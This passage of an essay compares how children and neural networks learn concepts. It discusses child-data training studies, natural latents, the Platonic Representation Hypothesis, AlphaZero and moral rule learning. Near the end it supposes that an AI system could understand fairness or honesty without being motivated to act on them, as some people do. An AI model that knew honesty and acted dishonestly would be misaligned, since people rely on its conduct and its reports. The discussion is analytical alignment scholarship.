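| Social exchange | People answer, correct and point things out | Records of other people's exchanges |

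The word counts in *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) mean that the model reads between ten thousand and a million times as many words as the child hears. Models and children differ less in action than they used to, because developers now also train models to run programs and use software and receive the results, though this is still very different from dropping a cup. On the other hand, a model reads about tax law, organic chemistry and thousands of years of moral argument, which no child has met.

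### Networks trained on what children see and hear

The most direct way to test how much these differences matter is to train a network on what a child sees and hears. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained one on about 60 hours of video from a camera on a single child's head, and the speech recorded with it. Training made the network's representation of a video frame more similar to its representation of the words spoken at that moment, and less similar to its representations of other words. The network learned to match words, such as names of objects, to pictures, including pictures from outside the child's home. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the method to three children, and it worked for each of them, although how well the speech matched the scene varied among them.

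Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained networks on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. That is about seven months of one child's waking life if, as they assume, a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. The networks had to pick which of four photographs matched a word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best network scored 81.6%, but its image-processing part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures. Networks whose image-processing part had learned only from the children's videos still beat guessing but did far worse, however much data they had.

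The difference appeared when the networks had to learn words from a child's cluttered view of a room. It was probably not in recognising the test photographs, because both kinds of visual system could sort these into categories almost perfectly. Frank and colleagues conclude that tracking which words and objects occur together can teach a learner many nouns, but only if the learner already has good visual representations. They add that children might learn these representations from data or partly inherit them from evolution. The result therefore fits a nativist account, but a child, unlike a network watching recorded video, also controls where she looks and can pick up objects.

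Most of the speech did not help with learning object names. A language model classified only about 10% of the frames as showing what the speaker was referring to, and a check by human raters suggested the true figure was about 16%. Training the best network on only the matching frames raised its score to 88.8%. This supports the idea that children learn nouns mostly from a few clear moments, but it also means that the raw statistics of a child's day are much messier than the table of canaries and oaks.

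Children also learned at a different pace. At the age of one they recognised few of the test words, although they had already had more hours of experience than the networks' training data contained. They then improved very rapidly in their second year, while the networks improved much more gradually as the researchers gave them more data. The comparison is rough, since the networks were trained on the same frames many times in random order and the children's scores came from parents' reports of which words their children knew. Still, if children were only accumulating the same statistics, it would be odd for them to start so late and then overtake the networks so quickly.

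Language alone was a surprisingly good source of adult-like meaning. Frank and colleagues compared how similar nouns were in their best network with how related adults judged them to be, and found a correlation of at most 0.31. A word2vec program trained only on transcripts of the same videos reached 0.45. The pictures added some information that the transcripts lacked, but the words people said were more useful than the objects in view for matching adults' judgements.

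Researchers have also trained language models on child-sized amounts of text. Feng and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens. The model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair about 67% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. It did no better than guessing on basic facts about the world. It also scored close to 50% on a test of whether it would infer that a made-up category has the properties of the larger category that contains it. A child makes this inference about dolphins on hearing that they are mammals, and the ability to make it is close to what many people mean by having a concept.

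The models were trained on 2.8 million tokens, well below what even a young child hears, so the result does not show that the language children hear contains too little to teach these concepts. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4, and these models improved more on meaning and world knowledge as the data grew. But GPT-4 was trained on much of the web, so its conversations may have included knowledge that real parents leave unsaid. Besides the amount of data, the models' performance also correlated with differences between families in the mix of words and in how people took turns and responded to one another.

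The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train good language models on little data. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), its latest call for papers, sets a limit of 100 million words. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes this as roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. The standard collection resembles a child's input more in size than in content, since it includes adult conversation, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles alongside speech to children. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first version was the kind of language a child might plausibly encounter, and later versions raised the child-oriented share to 70%. A model that does well in the competition shows that a network can learn from a small amount of language, but not necessarily from the language a child hears.

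The kind of text a model is trained on affects what it learns. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia, in English and French. Training on Wikipedia consistently gave better results on tasks that depend on meaning, while training on speech to children improved judgements of grammar when a model learned only one language.

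So far, the networks trained on the most childlike input have not developed the most human-like knowledge. The language models that organise everyday objects much as people do were trained on far more text than any person reads, and most of it was very different from what a young child sees and hears. This counts against the premise that a network learns from the same statistics as a person. The network could still learn human concepts, because very different data might lead to the same concepts, but someone who believes this needs a reason other than shared experience.

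### Bodies, memory and starting points

Emergentists themselves give reasons to doubt that a language model learns as a person does. Infants sometimes reach to place A for a toy hidden at B, and emergentists explain this mistake with a model of how people plan a reach. In the model, neuron-like units represent the possible directions. When someone hides the toy at B, activity rises for that direction. The simulated baby then has to wait a few seconds, during which the memory of earlier reaches to A raises activity for that direction and can lead the baby to reach to A.

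McClelland and colleagues report that experimenters can make the error appear or disappear, as this model predicts, by changing the length of the delay, the number of earlier reaches to A, or how eye-catching the lids are. The model also explains why changing the baby's posture helps. The baby plans her reach relative to her own body, so after the change her old plan no longer resembles the one she needs.

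Another of their examples is stepping. Young babies make walking movements when an adult holds them upright, then stop for months. They stop because their legs have become heavier, and counterbalancing the extra weight brings the steps back. The older explanation was that the developing brain suppresses the movements.

On this view, what infants do depends on their arms, legs, posture and past movement, and a language model has none of these. If such experience also shapes the concepts they later develop, emergentism itself predicts that a network trained on text will have gaps in its concepts. This objection does not assume that any knowledge is innate.

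It is hard to say how large the gaps would be. A network does not need to have made the A-not-B error, which infants outgrow, to understand that hidden toys still exist. People learn concepts such as "mortgage" and "prime number" mainly through language, so a network's lack of arms should matter little for these. It might matter more for "slippery" or "heavy", although people write about these too. Pain is a difficult case because nobody first learns what it is by reading, even though people have written a great deal about it.

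Neural networks and brains also differ in memory. When a network quickly learns something that conflicts with what it already knows, it can lose much of its older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic interference. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this because the hippocampus records new events quickly and helps the neocortex absorb them slowly. A language model learns gradually from a huge mixture of text in pretraining, so interference probably affects which concepts it forms then less than how well it keeps its knowledge up to date.

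Saxe and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to think that differences in learning might not matter. They proved that if two networks trained in the same environment both solve the task with the smallest possible weights, they will represent the same items as similar, even though their individual units behave differently. Networks that start with small random weights come close to meeting this condition. Saxe and colleagues speculate that this could explain why brain studies find similar patterns in people and monkeys.

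But when they started two networks with large random weights, both learned the correct answers and yet the similarities between items differed from one network to the other. This would affect how the networks handle new facts. Suppose each network learns that a pine has some new property, by changing only the weights from its hidden layer to that property. Its prediction for another item, such as a rose, is then

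(h_rose · h_pine) / |h_pine|²

where h is the pattern of hidden activity for an item and the dot multiplies two patterns unit by unit and adds up the results. If the two networks represent the rose and the pine as similar to different degrees, they will extend the new fact differently. They had the same data, the same design and the same answers to every question in training, and they still would not fully agree on the new case.

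Large starting weights are a special condition, and modern training methods may well avoid the problem. The example shows only that the conclusion does not follow from shared data without a further assumption about learning. There is little evidence about how far that assumption can be relaxed. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, point out that studies reporting that networks resemble brains have mostly relied on one learning rule.

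### Whether nurture outweighs nature for AI

Someone who accepts all these differences might still think that training data matter much more than design. The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* imagines an AI system with the equivalent of a human childhood, including a loving family and playmates. It says most alignment researchers would probably predict an alien mind, but argues that for a sufficiently capable system the upbringing would matter more than the transistors or the learning algorithm. For example, the best way to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to study the model's weights. The essay also predicts that GPT-3 and a network of an older design would behave much the same if trained to the same accuracy.

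The case is stronger for language models than for AI in general, because these models learn to produce human writing. Engineers often transfer abilities from one network to another by training the second on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation. Pretraining can be seen as distillation from millions of human brains. Some experiments also support the case. Repainting the training pictures made image classifiers rely on shape instead of texture, with no change in their design. In the comparison of Wikipedia with speech to children, the same pattern appeared in three architectures.

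*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model gets only about as much input as a child does, its inductive bias, including its architecture and starting weights, dominates. Trillions of tokens can overcome much of that bias, so nurture could outweigh nature for a large language model even if it doesn't for a small one or for a child.

Critics in the alignment field reply that people have hoped for this conclusion more than they have argued for it. The same reasoning, they say, would apply to an imaginary program with unlimited computing power that considers every process that could have produced the text and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It would have the same data and the same goal of predicting the next word, and it would predict extremely well. Yet it might do so by simulating the physical world in complete detail, including the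 writers' brains, without using anything like the concept of a dog. Sharing data and an objective is therefore not enough to show that two systems share concepts, and researchers would have to compare the concepts inside them.

Defenders can fairly answer the example of the imaginary program by saying that real networks, like brains, have limited computing power and must compress what they learn. But the argument then depends on shared limits as well as shared data, and whether the limits of a brain and a data centre are similar enough is an empirical question.

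The supporting examples are also weaker than they look. Predicting what a model will write about Rome is a version of the prediction test, which a human simulator would pass. The three architectures in the English and French study were all variants of one design, BERT, so the study provides little evidence about very different designs. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* concedes that large models fresh from pretraining are "pretty alien", and calls the question essentially empirical.

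Data seem to have a very large influence on what a network learns, and people who predict alien concepts from the hardware or the learning algorithm alone probably give this too little weight. But this influence does not guarantee human concepts. The essay's other main reason for optimism does not depend on human data. The essay suggests that only a small range of minds work well, so accurate networks tend to form the same abstractions, as when different image classifiers all develop units that detect curves.

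## Whether the world itself fixes which concepts are learned

Curve detectors probably recur because curves are useful for describing almost any scene. If the concepts "dog" and "temperature" were useful in the same general way, a learner might learn them whether its biases came from evolution, data or an engineer. The dispute between nativists and emergentists would then matter much less for AI.

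The best-known version of this idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for predicting other things. In an example from *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a description of every atom in an apple would take something like 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The hypothesis makes three claims:

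- Compact summaries exist. A small amount of information about one part of the world is enough to predict most of its effects on distant parts.
- People use these summaries, and many ordinary human concepts correspond to them.
- A wide variety of learners converge on the same summaries.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A part of the world might have several equally good summaries, and different learners might settle on different ones. Networks might also converge on summaries that people do not use, which would make AI systems similar to one another but alien to people.

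### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of the idea in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is one that a learner infers rather than observes directly, like the temperature behind the readings of several thermometers. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

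She can have that guarantee if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, observing X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any fairly large region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

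The conditions are easier to check for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The share of heads in a batch has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 0.014, so an estimate of the bias from either batch alone will usually fall between 0.67 and 0.73. The bias therefore meets the redundancy condition approximately. It meets the mediation condition exactly. If the first batch has 720 heads, an observer who does not know the bias should expect roughly 720 in the second, but one who knows it is 0.7 should expect 700 whatever happened in the first.

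Other variables meet only one of the conditions:

| Variable | Makes the batches independent? | Can be worked out from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether most flips in a batch are heads | No | Almost always |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No, only from the first |

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. A redundant variable can be worked out from either part, so it is information they share, and a mediator must contain all such information.

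Therefore, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's mediates, hers is a function of his. Suppose Alice describes a coin by its bias, 0.7, and Bob describes it by its odds, 7 to 3. She can calculate the bias from his odds by dividing 7 by 10. If Bob's variable also includes the metal the coin is made of, she can ignore the metal, but Bob could not recover it from her variable. Translation is guaranteed in both directions only if both variables are natural latents.

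Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable guarantees Alice a translation. Bob might use the full record of one batch as his latent variable, since it mediates trivially. Alice therefore needs a variable that each batch determines on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If Bob's variable fails the mediation condition by at most m bits, and Alice's fails the redundancy condition by at most r bits for each part, then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the redundant variable is whether most flips in the first batch are heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits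 of uncertainty about this, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. Since the bias mediates exactly, someone who knows it has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so treating the flips as two large batches works better than treating them as 2,000 separate parts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts. It therefore does not solve Goodman's riddle, where one person expects the next emerald to be green and another expects it to be blue. It addresses the worry that a network could predict exactly as people do and still contain nothing that corresponds to their concepts. Even the imaginary program that simulates the whole physical world would contain the temperature of a gas, in the sense that its simulated molecules determine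 that temperature.

Finding the temperature in the program could still be very hard. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell say the learners have to work out which words refer to which variables. The learners also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and a different division might give a different natural latent.

Some parts of the world have no natural latent, and some familiar concepts do not quite qualify as one. For example, knowing that an animal is a dog does not make its bark independent of its paw print, because both also depend on its size. Perhaps "dog" is close enough, or perhaps the natural latent is something richer that includes size and age. The mathematics does not establish how many everyday concepts come close to meeting the conditions.

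Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect many learners to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part from another. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs has a reason to track it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on intuition about efficient learners and doesn't prove that neural networks use natural latents.

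### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also look for convergence directly by comparing networks that learned from different data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things outside. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world, and better networks model more of that world.

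Huh and colleagues describe three pressures that could make networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large ones from using their extra capacity for needlessly complicated representations.

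They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own code without losing anything. A certain type of learner discovers which observations tend to occur close together in time. Its measure of the similarity between observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them together. If two events occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, this is about 3.9. Changing the code does not change how often the events occur together, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only words would both arrive at 3.9.

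Colours come fairly close to this ideal. In language models, the distances between colour words resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors lose information. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no photograph can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. One of its objections is that a statistical model of events is not a representation, so representations could not be converging on it.

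Huh and colleagues measured convergence using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, an average of 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and full agreement is noise or a major difference.

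### Tests of the convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is that larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises the score that two unrelated networks would get. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks provide more chances for a good match by luck.

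Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer went with the right pictures, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They set a threshold that the shuffled data rarely exceeded and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below the threshold counting as zero. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17. Before the correction, a common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For the share of matching neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

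They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this is too narrow. They connected all the items in each representation into a single network of lines with the smallest possible total length, then checked whether two models' networks connected the same pairs. This measure depends on how the whole collection is arranged, not just on each item's closest neighbours. Agreement was also higher between more capable models on this measure. But when they also required the line lengths to match, agreement fell and the trend with capability flattened.

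*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the proof about an idealised world implies that the distances should agree as well. The evidence so far supports a weaker kind of convergence than the proof predicts.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may both place two pictures close together because it contains nothing closer. With millions of items, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the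 collection alone does not explain the drop.

Agreement between image and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, about the same proportion as in the original test (ten out of 1,024). They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Longer descriptions of each picture increased agreement but did not close the gap, and the improvement stopped at around 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues used RSA on pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, agreement between image and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within a single category of picture, however, it was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models for that category. The division between shared categories and unshared details may therefore be less clear than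 they suggest.

They also looked at newer language models, keeping the vision models fixed. Language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer aligned better with the vision models, although the original trend partly continued on two older tests of language ability. Better vision models might change this result.

Other work suggests that convergence depends on what the learners have in common. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, who found that alignment varies with how similar two kinds of data are and how much information they share. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that learn to predict the same environment converge to some extent, within limits that depend on their design.

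Image and language models seem to group things into the same broad kinds, but it is harder to tell whether they learned this from the world or from the people who made the pictures and text. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also built the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

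*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations. The shuffling tests make it unlikely that chance explains all of the agreement about neighbours, but a real correlation can still come from the way people collected the data.

### AlphaZero

A better test would use a network trained without any human data. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes close. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became much stronger than any human player. Any chess concepts it shared with people could not have come from human games.

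In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. They used an ordinary chess program to score many positions on ideas such as material advantage, king safety and the mobility of the pieces. They then tested whether a simple formula could recover these scores from AlphaZero's internal activity. The formula worked for many of the concepts, and much better after training than before. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also came to resemble the ones that beginners learn from books.

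This is good evidence that some human chess concepts help in playing chess well and are not just tradition. However, recovering a concept from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it, and much of the evidence about units in image classifiers has the same weakness.

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lacked. In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the moves AlphaZero preferred from inferior alternatives. They kept the patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of the network and that were less typical of human games. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

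Four people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement might have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a machine. It does not show that they could learn all of them, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the patterns they could not teach to another network.

Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for convergence. AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal. People invented the rules, and DeepMind's engineers designed the network to receive the position as a grid. AlphaZero therefore shows only that a system trained without human data can converge on human concepts when it faces the same problem as people.

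### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems converge on the same concepts almost entirely because they are similar to each other, not because of a fact about the world. For instance, a system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera will not. Someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. A system with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all, because it can store a separate response to every situation.

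One of the essay's examples is about goals. Two systems can flip the pixels in a grid of 36 black and white pixels. They see the same grid and have the same limits on the length of their programs. One gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white border around a black square. According to the essay, the first system should form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second should form "border" and "middle".

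A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied under the essay that the hypothesis is about systems with broad abilities. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to need both concepts as their abilities grew. A narrow system may use only a few of the natural abstractions, and systems with similar senses or goals will tend to use more of the same ones. On this view, an unnatural set of concepts is possible, but reasoning with it would take vastly more computing power or data. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge on the same abstractions.

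Another reply puts both systems on the same grid. Each now has to predict the other, so the system that cares about halves also has a reason to learn about borders. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim, since "border" is useful to that system only because another system cares about borders. Similarly, a network might learn many human concepts because it has to predict people, not because every intelligent system would need them.

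The reply about broad abilities seems right for infrared light. It is less convincing as a general rule, because defenders of the hypothesis could explain any failure to converge by saying the system was not "sufficiently capable". To make the hypothesis testable, they would need to say in advance how capable and general a system has to be, and which concepts it should then have.

### Natural or only convergent

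*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest alternative, based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but look alike because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. But this shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks. The essay suggests that learners likewise converge on the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and may stop converging when these change.

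The essay expects different concepts to depend on different things:

| What a learner shares with people | Concepts it would probably share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| A similar size and environment as well | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools |
| Human data, or a reason to study Earth | Apples, chairs, money, promises |

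A learner's senses also affect which concepts it learns, so an animal that relies on sonar would have some concepts that people lack. A network's design can affect which concepts it learns even when the data stay the same, and the essay interprets the vision network that classified pictures at several resolutions as an example of this.

The essay accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, but denies that convergence is itself evidence of natural abstractions. Two similar networks with similar training might share a concept because the world makes it useful to almost any learner, or because the networks are alike. The difference matters when conditions change. People can expect a more capable system with a different design to still have a natural concept, but if a concept is only convergent, further training or strong optimisation might cause the system's version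 to drift away from the human one.

Several commenters on the essay found the two hypotheses hard to tell apart. One argued that the pressures behind natural abstractions are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well and to use limited time and memory efficiently. If these pressures are enough to make learners converge on a concept, that concept is in effect a natural one. The commenter added that if learners had to share more than these pressures to converge, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting.

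The two hypotheses are therefore probably best seen as different guesses about how much learners must have in common. Experiments could narrow this down by keeping the environment the same and changing one thing about the learner at a time, such as its senses, goals or design. Comparing more language models trained on nearly the same text will not help much, because both hypotheses predict that the models will be similar.

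### Objects, theories and purposes

The answer probably also varies with the kind of concept. The case for convergence is fairly strong for physical objects. The parts of an apple move together, which makes "object" a useful concept for almost anything that has to predict or handle things of about that size. The case is weaker for the boundaries between kinds of object. Any learner could measure the differences between a mug and a bowl, but the line between the two categories depends partly on what people drink and how they hold the container.

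Scientific concepts have to support accurate predictions across many situations, so they are good candidates for natural concepts. But a concept can work very well in some conditions and less well in others. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity this is only approximately true, though the difference is too small to notice in everyday life. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to hope that the best current concepts will carry over into later theories, if those concepts are natural latents and the theories agree about the relevant observations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will find an AI system's new concepts easy to understand.

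Units of measurement show how a natural concept and an arbitrary one can be closely connected. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, one commenter pointed out that different cultures have used metres, yards and cubits. If history ran again, the commenter argued, people would probably choose other units, but they would still have the concept of distance and still think that trees are taller than grass.

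Social concepts such as money depend on what people do. A banknote and a good forgery may be almost identical physically, but they differ in who printed them and whether people will accept them. Learning this difference is very useful for predicting human behaviour, so "money" may be a natural concept for a learner whose environment includes people. A learner that never dealt with people might have no use for it.

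Concepts made for a particular purpose are the least likely to come from the world alone. A poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and a wildflower in a meadow. A network can learn to use the word "weed" from what farmers and gardeners write, but a learner that studied only plants would be unlikely to form the concept.

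## Where human values come from, and what a network could learn of them

A farmer who calls a poppy a weed wants it gone. A network can learn from farmers' writing which plants are weeds, and even why farmers dislike them, without any tendency to get rid of them. It can likewise learn moral concepts such as fairness without any tendency to act on them. This matters much more than it does with weeds, because people want an AI system to make choices that promote fairness as well as recognise what is fair.

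### Knowing what is fair and acting on it

Suppose two children each have to divide a cake with a friend who is out of the room. Both know that equal slices are fair. One cuts the cake in half. The other takes the bigger piece and smooths over the icing so that the friend won't notice, which she would have no reason to do if she didn't understand fairness. Nativists would say that both children were born with much of what they needed to form the concept of fairness, while emergentists would say that both learned it from experience. Neither theory explains why only one of them shared the cake equally, because both children have the concept.

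The difference in motive could be innate or learned. One child may have been born more sympathetic, or her parents may have taught her to share. The dispute over nature and nurture therefore applies to motives as well as concepts, and the two answers may differ.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives sociopaths as a real example. He thinks they can correctly answer questions about honour and justice without being moved by either. He cites a class that tried to teach empathy to psychopaths and apparently only made them better at faking it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is hard to doubt that some people understand a moral rule perfectly well and don't care about it.

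Language models in particular might learn moral concepts without the matching motives, because they are pretrained to predict what swindlers write as well as what their victims write, and a good understanding of fairness helps with both.

Understanding a concept does make it easier to acquire a motive based on it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could know what honesty means without being honest. But he argues that because current systems understand such concepts early in their development, the concepts are more likely to shape what the systems want. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene until very recently.

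### Two accounts of how people learn moral rules

Moral nativists such as John Mikhail think that people have an innate moral grammar, a set of principles that organises their moral judgements before they are taught any morality. For example, most children who learn that it is wrong to break a promise take this as a rule about their own promises, not a duty to minimise promise-breaking in general. People also distinguish between making a classmate cry on purpose and doing so as a side effect of setting off a fire alarm. Nativists argue that children hear too little about these distinctions to have learned them, much as Carruthers argues about sentences containing "herself".

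Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could learn these distinctions by ordinary statistical inference. Their argument relies on the size principle. When all the evidence fits two hypotheses, and one covers only some of the cases the other covers, the evidence favours the narrower one.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence with the ten-sided one. If she has one die of each size, the probability that she picked the six-sided one is about 83%.

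The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a school has a rule about mud in the hall. On the narrow reading, pupils must not bring mud in. On the broad reading, they also must not leave mud that someone else brought in. If there are n possible violations of the narrow rule and 2n of the broad one, and the child hears about a random sample of violations, each particular violation has a probability of 1/n on the narrow reading and 1/(2n) on the broad one. After the teacher has scolded five pupils, all for bringing mud in, the likelihood ratio is

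(1/n)⁵ / (1/2n)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

in favour of the narrow rule. A child who started with even odds should now be 97% sure of it. A child who thought the broad rule was ten times as likely to begin with should still prefer the narrow one, by 3.2 to 1. But if the teacher scolds even one pupil for walking past someone else's mud, the narrow reading is out.

The strength of this inference depends on how much broader one rule is than the other. If 90% of the violations of the broad rule were also violations of the narrow one, the same five scoldings would favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1. It also depends on how the examples come about. A teacher can easily spot a pupil in muddy boots but may not notice one who fails to fetch a mop, so she might scold only the first even if her rule is broad.

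A more serious limitation is that the size principle does not explain why the child considers these two readings. If all five scoldings happened before lunch, the size principle alone would favour "Don't bring mud in before lunch", which is a smaller rule than either of the others. Children presumably ignore this rule because they give it a very low prior. They also have to be able to tell doing from allowing before they can wonder which one a rule covers. A nativist could reasonably say that this prior and this distinction are innate.

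Part of that prior may come from learning. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that after only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, people inferred that a new rule forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. In the mud example, one scolding supports the narrow reading by only 2 to 1, so people who are confident after a single example must already expect rules to be narrow. This expectation could be an innate bias, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that it is an overhypothesis, like the one about bags of marbles. Most of the rules people have met forbid actions, so they expect the next one to do the same.

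Similar explanations work for other features of morality. Some rules protect only members of a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue from experiments and a computational model that people can readily learn such rules without an innate tribal bias, because statistical inference leads them to the narrower rule when all the evidence fits it. People also tend to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is permitted. Children could infer this principle from the way adults teach, because if a parent lists what is forbidden, everything else is probably allowed. Mikhail instead treats the principle as part of the innate moral grammar.

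These accounts show that general-purpose inference could produce several distinctions that nativists thought had to be innate, but it is less clear that children learn them this way. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions, so a good theory has to explain how people learn broad rules as well as narrow ones.

May also doubts that adults change their morals in the same way, by inferring rules from what authorities tell them. Attitudes to gay people in the United States improved over a few decades among the old as well as the young. He thinks a better explanation is that many people had a child or friend who came out, and then noticed that they could not consistently accept that person while rejecting other gay people.

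### What a reader could infer from text

A language model could make many of the same inferences. Its training text contains a huge number of accusations, apologies and court judgments, and the model can learn from these what conduct people object to. The text also contains material a young child seldom hears, such as laws on negligence, so the model often does not have to guess from examples whether a rule covers omissions.

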